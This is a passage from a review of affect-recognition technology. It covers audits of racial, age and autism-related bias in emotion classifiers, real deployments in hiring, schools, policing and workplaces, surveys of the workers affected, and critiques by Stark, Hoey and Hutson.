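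An auditor can show that software treats groups unequally without knowing what the people in the pictures feel. For example, the software might give a slightly smiling face an anger score of 5 and the same face with darker skin a score of 30. At least one score misdescribes the expression, but the comparison doesn't show which, and both may be wrong about the person's feelings.

In *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces* (2022), Raina, Monares and colleagues used artificial faces because real people never make exactly the same expression. They generated male faces with African or European features, then made a lighter copy of each African face and a darker copy of each European one. They set ten facial movements, one at a time, to levels from 0 to 100 percent, which gave 224 images.

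Skin colour alone changed the output of all three networks tested, but not in a consistent direction. Intel's emotion classifier gave resting faces with African features higher anger scores and lower happiness scores when their skin was darker, while darkening the European faces made no significant difference. A classifier trained on AffectNet gave higher fear scores to the lighter versions. The third network, which estimates facial movements to detect pain, gave higher estimates for some movements on darker skin and for others on lighter skin.

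About 64 percent of the faces in AffectNet's training set are White. Raina and colleagues doubt that this imbalance explains all the differences in results, because neither skin colour consistently did worse. Software trained on photographs may also respond oddly to computer-generated faces, so the size of these differences may not carry over to real people.

### Basketball portraits

Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), an early audit of two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, used 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. In an article for The Conversation, she explains that she chose these portraits because the players are similar in age, clothing and athleticism and all look at the camera.

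On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. When Rhue compared players who smiled equally, Face++ still scored Black players as angrier, however broadly they smiled. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black employee scored by such a service would therefore have to smile more than a White colleague to get the same score.

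Rhue illustrates the Face++ pattern with two smiling players, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward. Face++ gave them nearly equal smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison, who is Black, 27 percent angry and Hayward, who is White, 0.13 percent angry.

Matching on smiles is less exact than copying an artificial face. Two players with the same smile score may hold their brows differently. If a service measures smiles less accurately on dark skin, the scores used for matching are biased too. Some of the gap could therefore reflect real differences in expression. The products have also changed since 2018.

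### Smiling and neutral faces labelled negative

Khan and Stinson, who looked for posed pictures in AffectNet and RAF-DB, also tested a leading network trained on each dataset. They ran both networks on FairFace, a collection of photographs in which annotators had recorded each person's apparent race. They then checked a sample of the results by eye to see whether each person was smiling or neutral. The table covers the faces the networks labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

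| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Some other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

The differences from White faces were statistically significant for neutral faces in every group. For smiling faces they were significant in every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people.

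Khan and Stinson reason that smiles would make up the same share of an unbiased network's negative labels for every race. That holds only if people of every race smile equally often in FairFace. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 people smile in one group and 700 of 1,000 in another, and the software labels 10 percent of smiling faces and 40 percent of other faces as negative in both groups. Smiles then make up 50 of the 250 negative labels in the first group (20 percent) and 70 of 190 in the second (37 percent), although the software treats both groups alike. Some of the racial gap might arise this way.

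Whatever the cause, the labels were of little use, because almost nine in ten negative labels on Indian faces in the sample went to people who were smiling or showing no expression.

One of the two networks was the AffectNet classifier that Raina and colleagues tested, which predicted more fear in faces with lighter skin. The two results are compatible because Khan and Stinson did not count fear as a negative label. Together, they suggest that no single adjustment for skin tone would correct the software. Only 4 percent of the images Khan and Stinson sampled from the two training datasets showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to check whether annotators had labelled those people differently.

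### Race, sex and age in posed photographs

Psychologists say a measure has measurement invariance if it gives the same reading for the same quantity whichever group a person belongs to. A thermometer that reads two degrees high in one hospital and correctly in another lacks this property, so it cannot be used to compare their patients. Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, tested two popular programs for it, FaceReader and the free DeepFace, whose emotion network was trained on FER2013.

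The audit used posed photographs from two sets of mostly White European faces and two sets of Taiwanese faces. To exclude unclear expressions, it kept only pictures for which at least 90 percent of human raters agreed on the emotion. The table shows how often each program gave the expected label.

| Expression | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
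|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93% | 68% | 65% |
| Angry | 98% | 65% | 86% | 62% |
| Sad | 100% | 59% | 79% | 48% |

Overall, FaceReader matched 99.6 percent of the labels on Western faces and 89 percent on Taiwanese ones, even though Li and colleagues used its model for East Asian faces. This gap understates the difference, because more than half of the Taiwanese pictures showed happy faces, the easiest kind. If each emotion counted equally, accuracy on Taiwanese faces would be about 78 percent.

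Age explains part of the gap. Only the Taiwanese sets included older adults, and FaceReader matched 77 percent of the labels on older faces and 92 percent on younger Taiwanese faces. The result for older adults rests on just 88 pictures, but it has a plausible explanation, because *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020) notes that wrinkles and scars can change how a facial movement looks. Neither program was more accurate for one sex than for the other.

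Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use the programs' happiness scores to compare cultures. Their data support comparing posed smiles, but most happy judo winners did not smile, so a program that detects smiles equally well in Taiwan and Sweden may still miss most of the happiness in both.

### Emotions guessed from a neutral face

Auditors can test models that process images and text together without using any facial expressions. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) used 2,100 short descriptions of emotional events, such as a former friend spreading rumours, and 400 photographs of people with neutral faces. They asked four open models which emotion the person would mainly feel. Some versions of the question described the person in words, such as "a Black male", and others showed only the photograph.

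When the question named the person's race, the models answered "anger" about 39 percent more often for Black people than for Asian people. They chose shame most often for Asian people, and guilt more often for White people than for Latinos. They chose anger more often for men and, in most groups, sadness more often for women. With only a photograph, the racial differences were smaller, though the models still chose anger most often for Black people. The models correctly identified the person's race from the photograph 77 percent of the time, so an inability to recognize race does not fully explain the smaller differences. Among photographs of Black people, the models chose anger most often for those with the darkest skin.

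Kamruzzaman and colleagues hold that a fair model should give the same answer for everyone unless race or gender matters to the event. They acknowledge that this is a standard of fair treatment, not a finding about how people react. For example, women and men might on average feel differently about being followed at night, and the audit could not show whether a model got that difference right.

Such associations may come from the training data. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a large collection of web images, found men overrepresented among faces classified as angry or disgusted and women among those classified as happy. The links with age and race were weaker. Because the audit used software to classify the expressions, its results may partly reflect how the software reads faces rather than what the images show. The stereotypes also vary between kinds of system. In *Happy Young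 Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), eight image generators produced more older, male and White faces when prompted with words for negative emotions, whereas the systems that Rhue and Kamruzzaman's team tested linked anger with Black people.

### Autistic and non-autistic expressions

Software can also fail a group whose members move their faces differently. Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, recorded 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ as they posed anger, happiness and sadness. Each person posed each emotion 16 times in silence and 16 times while saying a set sentence, which gave 4,896 recordings. The researchers tracked facial movements with a phone camera and transferred them to one standard virtual face before measuring how jerky they were, so that face shape would not affect the result. They also accounted for alexithymia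 (trouble describing one's feelings), which is common among autistic people.

To show anger, autistic participants lowered their brows less than non-autistic participants did and used their mouths more. Their smiles were smaller and more puckered, with less movement around the cheeks and eyes. To show sadness, they tended to raise the upper lip more. People high in alexithymia, autistic or not, made angry and happy faces that differed less from each other.

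A classifier trained mostly on non-autistic faces would probably read these expressions less accurately. In AFFDEX 2.0, for example, a lowered brow adds to the anger score, so an autistic person who frowns mainly with the mouth could get a lower score. A smaller smile could also fall below a program's threshold for reporting happiness. As an invented example, suppose smile strength follows a bell curve and the threshold catches 84 percent of non-autistic smiles. If autistic smiles were weaker by half a standard deviation on average, the program would catch about 69 percent of them. Newer models may have a related weakness. *Reading Smiles* (Mallol-Ragolta, Schuller and co-authors, 2025) found that ten models that process images and text did worse on AffectNet faces whose teeth were not visible.

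Engineers could add autistic faces to the training data, but the labels would matter as much as the number of faces. Keating and colleagues cite studies in which non-autistic observers rated autistic expressions as odd or less accurate. If such observers labelled the data, the network would learn their mistakes. A separate model for autistic people would also fit them only roughly, because their expressions varied more from person to person than non-autistic people's did, and using it would require identifying who is autistic.

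The study used small samples, covered only three emotions, and included only posed expressions. Keating and colleagues mention an earlier study in which observers found autistic people's happy faces harder to recognise only when they were posed, so the gap could be smaller for spontaneous faces.

An audit that compares people making the same expression would miss this problem. If an autistic and a non-autistic person made the same small smile, the software might give both the same low happiness score and appear fair. To find the disadvantage, an auditor has to compare people who feel the same emotion, even if their faces differ, and so has to know what they feel. Keating and colleagues knew only which emotion they had asked people to pose.

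### Whether balanced data can repair the software

Evidence of bias does not prove that affect recognition fails, because a biased instrument can still measure something real. For example, a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can read too high on dark skin, but engineers can correct it because a blood test gives the true value.

A tool can also be unbiased but useless. The second network that van Elburg and colleagues tried classified every face in the simulator as neutral, so its results did not differ between passengers.

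Removing bias can still help people, as the invented figures for the woman at her desk illustrate. Software that called each of her scowls anger would report anger 12 times in 100 moments and be right 3 times. If a colleague with darker skin had the same habits, but the software also reported anger for one in ten of her faces without a scowl, it would report anger about 21 times and be right about 4 times. If balanced training data removed the extra errors, her false reports would fall from 17 to 9. But nine of the 12 remaining reports would still be false, as they are for the first woman, because the software would detect scowls more accurately but still treat every scowl as anger.

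The bias may be hard to remove. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, found demographic bias in all four face datasets they examined, and the most in AffectNet. Of the seven networks they tested, some of the more biased ones were at least as accurate as the less biased ones. Earlier studies they review found that bias often persisted after researchers balanced or otherwise corrected the data. Hosseini and colleagues still think biased data can make a network's bias worse, so they recommend addressing bias in both.

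Balancing the number of faces from each group also does not change the annotators' judgments. According to *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, people are slower and less accurate at naming the emotions of those outside their own group, and teachers consistently misread Black children as angrier than White children. If such observers labelled enough additional pictures of Black children to balance a dataset, a network trained on it would still learn their error.

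Some traits cannot validly be judged from a face. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the face that human ratings predicted about 75 percent of the time when asked about traits such as trustworthiness and competence. On competence, it matched the human stereotype 88 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for people. Even if engineers trained such a model to rate every race as equally competent on average, its rating of any one person would still rest on irrelevant facial features.

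Emotion is a less extreme case, since faces do carry some information about feelings. *A Critique of Automated Approaches to Code Facial Expressions* (2023) lists bias by skin colour and gender, and reliance on a particular theory of emotion, as separate problems with the software. Noldus, the company that makes FaceReader, has tested the program on FairFace as part of its work on reducing bias, but its account of that work treats the existence of universal facial expressions as generally agreed. Even if Noldus succeeds and FaceReader detects scowls equally well in all groups, users will still need other evidence that a scowling person is angry.

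## Observation of systems in use and surveys of people subjected to them

Employers, schools and police forces have used affect recognition on millions of people. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from journalists, campaign groups, vendors, and interviews with workers and job seekers. This evidence shows where the software has spread, which decisions it has influenced and how people experience it. Researchers cannot calculate an error rate from it, because they would need to compare the software's output with a record of what people felt, and such records rarely exist outside a laboratory.

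### Job interviews scored by camera

The American company HireVue sells software for recorded job interviews, in which candidates answer set questions on webcam. Until 2020 its algorithms could rank candidates partly by their facial movements. According to the Star Tribune's *Artificial intelligence powerful gatekeeper in hiring*, more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, were using the automated scoring in 2019, and it had analysed more than a million job seekers. Some universities were coaching students on how to look and speak for it.

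In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC's *In re HireVue* summarises the complaint. HireVue claimed to assess "cognitive ability", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", and listed "emotions" among the data it collected from each video. The company said that facial expressions determined 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score. Candidates could not see their scores or find out how the software calculated them.

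HireVue built its models from data on each employer's top performers to predict success in a job, which is easier to check than an emotion. If smiling candidates go on to sell more, a shop can use that fact without knowing whether they were happy. But HireVue's own research found that facial data added little even to these predictions. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, quotes HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, as saying that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

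A component can have a large weight in a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy. Zuloaga's explanation, in SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, was that what people say and what their faces do usually align, so the words already carried most of the information. Part of the facial score could also have been noise, and noise matters more to individual candidates than to the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the words make up 80 percent of a score and the face 20 percent, on comparable scales, and that the face is unrelated to the words or to later performance. Then

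correlation between the full score and the words alone = 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.97

An employer who checked only how well the scores predicted performance would hardly notice the effect of the facial score. But if the employer invited the top fifth of candidates, about one in seven of those invited would have been chosen because of the irrelevant facial score, and an equal number would have been rejected because of it.

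HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessments in early 2020, saying that language analysis had improved so much that video no longer added significant value. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the feature "wasn't worth the concern" it was causing. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the announcement came a year after EPIC's complaint. HireVue's two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to defend a controversial feature that barely improves its product.

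In the same announcement, HireVue published an audit by a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which concluded that, on fairness and bias, the product did what the company said it did. The audit examined one type of assessment, for people early in their careers, and HireVue released it nearly a year after dropping facial analysis. The audit is therefore not evidence that the facial scores were valid.

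Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue still analysed intonation after it stopped analysing faces. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors that the company was reviewing for bias. The American Civil Liberties Union has since alleged that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the allegations.

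### Microsoft's withdrawal from Azure Face

In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from Azure Face, its face-analysis service, and gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on emotions, whereas HireVue's reason for dropping facial analysis applied only to its own product.

Microsoft kept emotion recognition for a few controlled uses that help disabled people, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind users. This exception is easier to defend than most commercial uses. A blind person who asks about a friend's face may only want to know what a sighted person would see, so it is reasonable to judge the app by whether it agrees with human observers. The user can also combine the answer with what the friend is saying.

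Microsoft's withdrawal covered only software that infers emotion from faces. Edward Kang, a media scholar interviewed in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, thinks Microsoft's reasons apply equally to software that infers emotion from the voice, and worries that voice software will replace facial software. In the call centres he studied, operators could earn bonuses if the software rated their voices as pleasant enough.

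### Cameras on pupils

In Hong Kong, the start-up Find Solution AI sells 4 Little Trees, a learning platform that monitors pupils through a computer or tablet camera while they do homework and tests. CNN (2021) reported that the number of schools using it had risen from 34 to 83 in a year, and that it cost $10 to $49 per pupil per course. The software tracks points on the face and reports happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also records marks and how long pupils take to answer, forecasts their grades, and chooses exercises to fill gaps in their knowledge. Teachers receive reports on each pupil's strengths, weaknesses and motivation.

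The founder, Viola Lam, told CNN that the emotion recognition was 85 percent accurate in Hong Kong and that pupils who used the platform did 10 percent better in exams. CNN mentions no published test behind either figure and does not explain what counted as a correct reading. Software usually matches only 50 to 70 percent of the labels on spontaneous faces, so 85 percent suggests an easier test, perhaps with posed or selected faces.

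The exam claim is also doubtful because the platform gives pupils extra practice on their weak points, which could raise their marks even without the camera. Schools that buy such software may also differ from those that do not. To show that the face reading raises marks, the company would have to randomly assign similar pupils to versions with and without it and compare their results.

The best-documented classroom case is a high school in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, which ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) describes using local press accounts. ARTICLE 19 is a free-expression organisation that wants governments to ban emotion recognition, so its commentary is partisan, but the details it cites come largely from companies, school officials and Chinese journalists. In 2018 Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School unveiled a system from the camera manufacturer Hikvision that scanned pupils'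 faces every 30 seconds and classified the pupils by seven emotions and six behaviours. Pupils received an A, B or C. Twenty minutes into a lesson, a screen near the teacher listed the pupils classified as inattentive.

The school said it counted only one behaviour as negative, resting one's head on the desk, which teachers can see without any theory of emotion. But pupils noticed that attentive classmates sometimes got a C, and the related face-recognition cameras often failed when someone changed hairstyle or put on glasses. One pupil called the system "very inaccurate". A teacher reported sometimes glancing at the screen but never criticising a pupil for appearing on it. The school reportedly tried the system on only two classes, and accounts differ on whether it later scaled it back or removed it.

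Pupils also changed their behaviour. One said, "I haven't dared to be absent-minded in class", and some found that staring straight ahead was enough for the system to rate them as concentrating. Researchers usually collect training faces from people who gain nothing by faking an expression. If pupils learn which expression earns an A, it becomes weaker evidence of attention, however well the software performed before. At another school, in Inner Mongolia, pupils unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

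Software can also label pupils on the basis of its own likely errors. Taigusys, a company that also sells monitoring systems to prisons, combines its classroom readings with grades to sort pupils into types. A pupil whom the system reads as attentive but who gets bad marks is the "falsely earnest type". The mismatch could equally mean that the reading was wrong, or that an attentive pupil found the subject difficult.

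### Stations and interrogation rooms

ARTICLE 19 studied 27 Chinese companies, ten of which sold emotion recognition for public security. The researchers found them through academic databases, a company directory and news searches, and kept those for which they could find enough credible material. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common the technology is, and some of the firms may have closed. According to the Guardian's coverage, republished in the Taipei Times (2021), only Taigusys answered the newspaper's request for an interview.

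Police were to use the products to pick people out of a crowd, watch them more closely afterwards, and question suspects. One interrogation system, from CM Cross, rates the suspect's tension from "normal" to "additional inspection suggested". Several others estimate heart rate from video, but police could not use heart rate to tell a frightened innocent person from a guilty one.

The most specific claim of success comes from the railway station in Yiwu, in eastern China. According to a local news report, officials used an Alpha Hawkeye system to catch 153 "criminals" between October 2014 and October 2015. The report's headline was about people carrying two different identity cards. Nobody can tell whether the system did better than random checks without knowing how many travellers it flagged. Chinese researchers and vendors also cite SPOT, the American airport program, as a success, although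 its validation study had a similar weakness.

Interrogation software from Miaodong, a start-up in Guizhou province, was reputedly right 50 percent of the time at first, no better than chance if there were two possible answers. After local police shared recordings of interrogations, the company said that accuracy had risen to 80 percent. The meaning of these figures depends on whether the software was judging if a suspect was nervous, was lying or would eventually confess. If police officers supplied the correct answers, the 80 percent figure measures how often the software agreed with them. Another company, Xinktech, worked with officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video, so its software learned from the judgments of the people it was supposed to assist.

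In Britain, the dispute is over whether anyone used emotion recognition at all. In June 2024 the anti-surveillance group Big Brother Watch announced in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) that it had obtained documents about camera trials at eight railway stations over two years. The trials were mainly meant to detect trespassing, overcrowding and bicycle theft. In one part, according to TechSpot, the system took a picture when a passenger crossed a "virtual tripwire" at the ticket barriers and sent it to Amazon's Rekognition, which returns words such as HAPPY and CONFUSED. The documents listed 50 possible uses for the cameras. The Press and Journal reported that Network Rail, which runs the tracks and the largest stations, had written that the data could "measure satisfaction" and increase revenue from advertising and shops.

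A Network Rail spokesperson denied that any emotions had been analysed. The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* reports that Network Rail said it had used Rekognition to record age range and gender, and had ended that part of the trial. Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways* reports that the contractor, Purple Transform, said it had ruled out emotion detection during the trials and stored no images. The documents are good evidence of what the trials' planners considered, but they do not prove that anyone used emotion scores. Even if someone had, satisfaction would have been hard to infer from faces at a ticket barrier, because people there are mostly looking for their tickets.

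### Headsets, meetings and cars

Patents are a similarly uncertain guide to what companies do. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (August 2026), an article from the Financial Times, lists several from recent years. Microsoft filed one for recording body language and expressions in meetings. Amazon and Nvidia filed patents for inferring emotions from voices or other audio, and Meta patented a wearable device that would infer them from the wearer's voice and surroundings. According to the article, most patents never reach the market. It also describes a prototype at the office-rental company WeWork that was meant to track moods in shared workspaces but gave an uncomfortable smile a high score.

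Journalists have found better evidence of actual use. Ellen Cushing's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* (The Atlantic, spring 2026) describes the spread of such products. Cushing ran MorphCast, which analyses faces in video calls, during a meeting with her boss. The software rated her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises her other examples, including office chairs that the furniture company Framery tested with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the European Union banned emotion recognition at work.

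Software at the insurer MetLife has for years monitored the pitch and tone of call-centre workers' voices. If a worker sounds tired, a picture of a coffee cup appears on the screen, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that the chain is trying out headsets that recite recipes, alert managers to low stock and track how friendly workers are to customers.

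Friendliness and tiredness need different evidence. A restaurant wants its staff to sound friendly whatever they feel, so it could test the headset by asking customers whether the worker had been pleasant. The headset could still be unfair to people with unusual voices or accents, but the test would not require knowing anyone's inner state. Tiredness is an inner state, so MetLife would have to compare the coffee cup with how tired the workers were, because a flat voice can also come from boredom, a cold or the worker's usual way of speaking.

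Carmakers combine the measurement of visible movements and the inference of emotions in one product. ARTICLE 19 found that Chinese companies tended to group the detection of tired drivers with the detection of emotions. The UNI-T, a car that Chang'an promoted in 2020, warned drivers who yawned and blinked a lot, which a system can detect without inferring an emotion. A model from Great Wall Motors played faster music when it classified a reporter as "angry". A mistake there would lead only to unwanted music, but it could have far more serious consequences in a system demonstrated by the insurer Ping An, which used drivers' expressions to predict their risk of an accident. Ping An could test those predictions against its accident claims, which would show whether the expressions predict crashes but not whether the software had identified the emotions correctly.

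### Vendors' figures and market forecasts

Some vendors say they have compared their software with people's own reports. Panos Moutafis, chief executive of Zenus, which uses cameras to gauge the mood of crowds at events, told *Scientific American* for its article *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* that the system works indoors and outdoors, and on people in masks, hats and sunglasses. The company's checks included live tests in which people reported how they felt when the camera took their picture. This is the right kind of comparison, but how much it proves depends on the crowd. At an event where nearly everyone is enjoying themselves, a program that always output "happy" would look very accurate.

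Other claims go well beyond what the signal can support. The Australian start-up inTruth planned a wristband that would track emotions from heart rate and other bodily measurements. Its founder, Nicole Gibson, has described it as a coach that knows "what you're feeling and why you're feeling it", according to Startup Daily's *Tech companies are claiming their AI software can recognise human emotions* (2024). She has also suggested that employers could use it to predict post-traumatic stress disorder. But Siegel's team found that a pulse barely distinguishes happiness from sadness, and a pulse cannot reveal the reason for a feeling. Asked about the science, Gibson said the field had faced significant challenges but had changed a great deal in recent years. She attributed bias to the training data and promised to use diverse data, but that would not make a pulse more informative about emotion.

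Market forecasts often accompany such claims. The figures that journalists and researchers have quoted cannot all be describing the same thing.

| Forecast for the global market | Quoted by |
|---|---|
| $56 billion by 2024 | Time |
| $65 billion by 2024 | ARTICLE 19 |
| $34 billion in 2022, $62 billion by 2027 | Startup Daily |
| $446.6 billion by 2032 | Interactions |
| Tripling to $9 billion by 2030 | The Decoder |

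The last forecast puts the market at about $3 billion in 2026, less than a tenth of another forecast's figure for 2022. The forecasters probably define the market differently. One may count only software that names emotions, and another all of "affective computing", which could include sensors, cameras and services with many other uses. The table is therefore poor evidence of growth, and none of its figures shows how many people the software assesses. A single company's customer numbers can also overstate use. HireVue had more than 700 customers, but only about 20 percent of them, roughly 140, used its automated scoring. The rest had people review the videos.

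### What workers and job seekers report

Nazanin Andalibi, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and colleagues including Kat Roemmich have carried out several studies of people subjected to these systems. Andalibi reviews the work in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025). Her team first examined the industry's promises, using public information on 229 vendors of emotion recognition for employment and 86 patent applications. Vendors said their products would make hiring fairer, find the best candidates, and improve employees' performance and well-being.

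The team then surveyed 395 adults in the United States about hypothetical uses at work. A third saw no benefit to themselves. Those who did see benefits also had serious concerns, including loss of privacy, harm to their well-being and greater power for the employer. Some expected their work to suffer because they would be anxious and distracted by trying to make the system read them favourably. Several of these harms are the opposite of what the vendors promise. The answers describe expectations, though. People wary of a hypothetical system may get used to a real one or find it worse than they had imagined.

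Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers, who regarded emotion recognition as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers also concluded that it may enforce emotional labor, the work of displaying the feelings that a job demands, such as a waiter's cheerfulness. In another study, the team interviewed 14 American job seekers who had been through interviews that used emotion recognition. The job seekers worried that the software would require women to smile more, that companies would sell or leak the results, and that they had to put on expressions that felt unnatural. The only thing they liked was being able to interview remotely at a time they chose, which does not require emotion recognition.

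Interviews like these are good at revealing what kinds of concern exist but poor at showing how common each one is. If one job seeker in five had a particular worry, the chance that nobody in a random group of 14 would have it is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 percent. But if three of the 14 mentioned it, the true share could plausibly be between 5 and 51 percent. Volunteers for a study of emotion recognition may also feel more strongly about it than other people do.

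A larger survey, described in Startup Daily, found that only 12.9 percent of Australian adults supported face-based emotion recognition at work. Respondents considered it invasive, unethical, and highly prone to error and bias. Their belief that it makes errors is an opinion, though accuracy tests give it some support. One participant in an American study could not see how the technology could be "anything but destructive to minorities in the workplace". Evidence that the software treats racial groups differently has to come from audits like Rhue's, because such remarks show only what workers fear.

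Andalibi argues from the interviews that workers will have to manage their expressions whether or not the software works, either to hide their feelings from it or to avoid being misread. The faces of workers who do this all day, like those of the pupils in Hangzhou who stared straight ahead, become a worse guide to what they feel. An employer might see smile scores rise and wrongly conclude that morale had improved.

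Employers are also unlikely to discover the errors by themselves. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, studied the patents and warned that the technology's failures can be invisible and still influence important decisions. A company can see how the people it hired perform, and may notice if some disappoint. It never sees how rejected candidates would have performed, so its records would not show that the software had turned away a good candidate after misreading their face.

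## The arguments of Stark, Crawford and other critics, and the replies

Critics from media studies, law and philosophy have asked whether anyone should build, buy or forbid affect recognition. The finding that faces are a weak guide to feelings does not settle this question. The critics often combine three claims: that the inference from signal to feeling is invalid, that the systems harm people even when their readings are correct, and that the systems serve the people doing the watching at the expense of the people being watched. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

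### Choosing a theory of emotion

The media scholar Luke Stark and the computer scientist Jesse Hoey think that engineers make an ethical decision when they choose a definition of emotion. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Stark and Hoey classify systems by which theory of emotion they use and which data serve as a proxy for emotion. The data may be images of a face or a walk, tone of voice, a bodily measurement such as skin conductivity, a record of behaviour over time, or words and emoji.

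The paper summarized in Royer (2021), *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, draws on what the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls the "problem of parts". An angry woman may have a certain feeling, a fast pulse and a scowl, believe that someone has wronged her, and want to shout. The problem is to say which of these make up the anger and which only accompany it. Anyone who answers that all of them make up the anger faces Prinz's "problem of plenty", which is to explain how such different things form a single state.

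Stark and Hoey sort the theories into three families, though many theorists mix them. The last column of the table applies each family to the woman at her desk.

| Family of theories | What an emotion is | What a system would need to know about her |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | A distinctive conscious feeling, tied to bodily sensation | What she feels, or what is happening in her body |
| Evaluative | A judgment about something | What she is reacting to and what she thinks of it |
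| Motivational, including basic emotion theory | An inner state that drives behaviour | Which emotion is active, as her face or body shows it |

AFFDEX 2.0 belongs in the last row because it takes its formulas from a list that Ekman's circle compiled. Its proxy data are facial movements, and it keeps only one of the five parts of the woman's anger, the scowl.

The best reason for calling the choice of theory ethical is that it also affects who can correct the result. If an emotion is a feeling, a worker's own report is the natural check. If it is a judgment, her employer would have to find out what was on her screen. On the theory behind AFFDEX 2.0, the employer needs only a camera, and the software's output can contradict what she says.

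Hoey does not reject emotion modelling itself, and he helped develop Bayesian Affect Control Theory (BayesAct), which combines a sociological theory of cultural norms with the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. BayesAct predicts which emotions would be appropriate between particular people in a particular setting, and can steer a user towards the expected behaviour. Developers have used it in aids for people with dementia. Unlike a face classifier, it takes account of the situation, but somebody still has to decide whose norms count as appropriate. A method that helps an assistant speak tactfully to a confused patient could also be used to penalise a call-centre worker for sounding less cheerful than expected.

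In an earlier conference paper, *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, Stark and Hoey (2019) wrote that such models are claimed to have "a descriptive power that is also a prescriptive power". They argue that data on expression capture emotions only in part, but companies present the output as an objective measure, and people then adjust themselves to fit it. Whoever chose the model has therefore set a standard that other people must meet. Stark and Hoey also complain that engineers do research on human subjects without treating it as such. The FER2013 dataset, for example, consists of strangers' photographs from an image search.

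Pupils in Hangzhou stared straight ahead to earn a better rating, which is good evidence that people adjust their behaviour when they are being rated. But pupils also adapt to valid tests that affect their marks, so a better theory of emotion would not remove this effect.

### Physiognomy with a camera

Stark later went further in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written with Jevan Hutson, a technology policy advocate. Stark and Hutson ask lawmakers to abolish physiognomic AI, which they define as software that infers or ranks such things as people's character, capabilities and future social outcomes from their physical or behavioural characteristics. They include emotion analysis in this category, along with programs that claim to detect criminality or sexual orientation from a photograph. They call many of these products "the automation of the caliper".

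Stark and Hutson argue that physiognomy was baseless and racist, and that computer vision applied to people works by the same logic, because it sorts them by appearance and draws conclusions about what they are. If so, the fault lies in the method, not in a particular dataset, and rules about fairness or transparency cannot fix it. They conclude that legislators should ban the practice, and suggest consumer protection, biometric privacy and antidiscrimination law as routes.

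The argument is strongest for fixed features, since the shape of a skull is unrelated to honesty. It is weaker for expressions such as scowls, which are things people do. In the pooled studies, stronger feelings went with stronger expressions at a correlation of .30. Stark and Hutson's remark that these technologies predict no better than random number generators is therefore too sweeping, though it fits some cases, such as the models that tried to detect a robot's mistakes from its users' faces. They also cite Barrett's review as concluding that nobody can judge emotion just by looking at a face, but the review grades the evidence and finds some of it better than chance.

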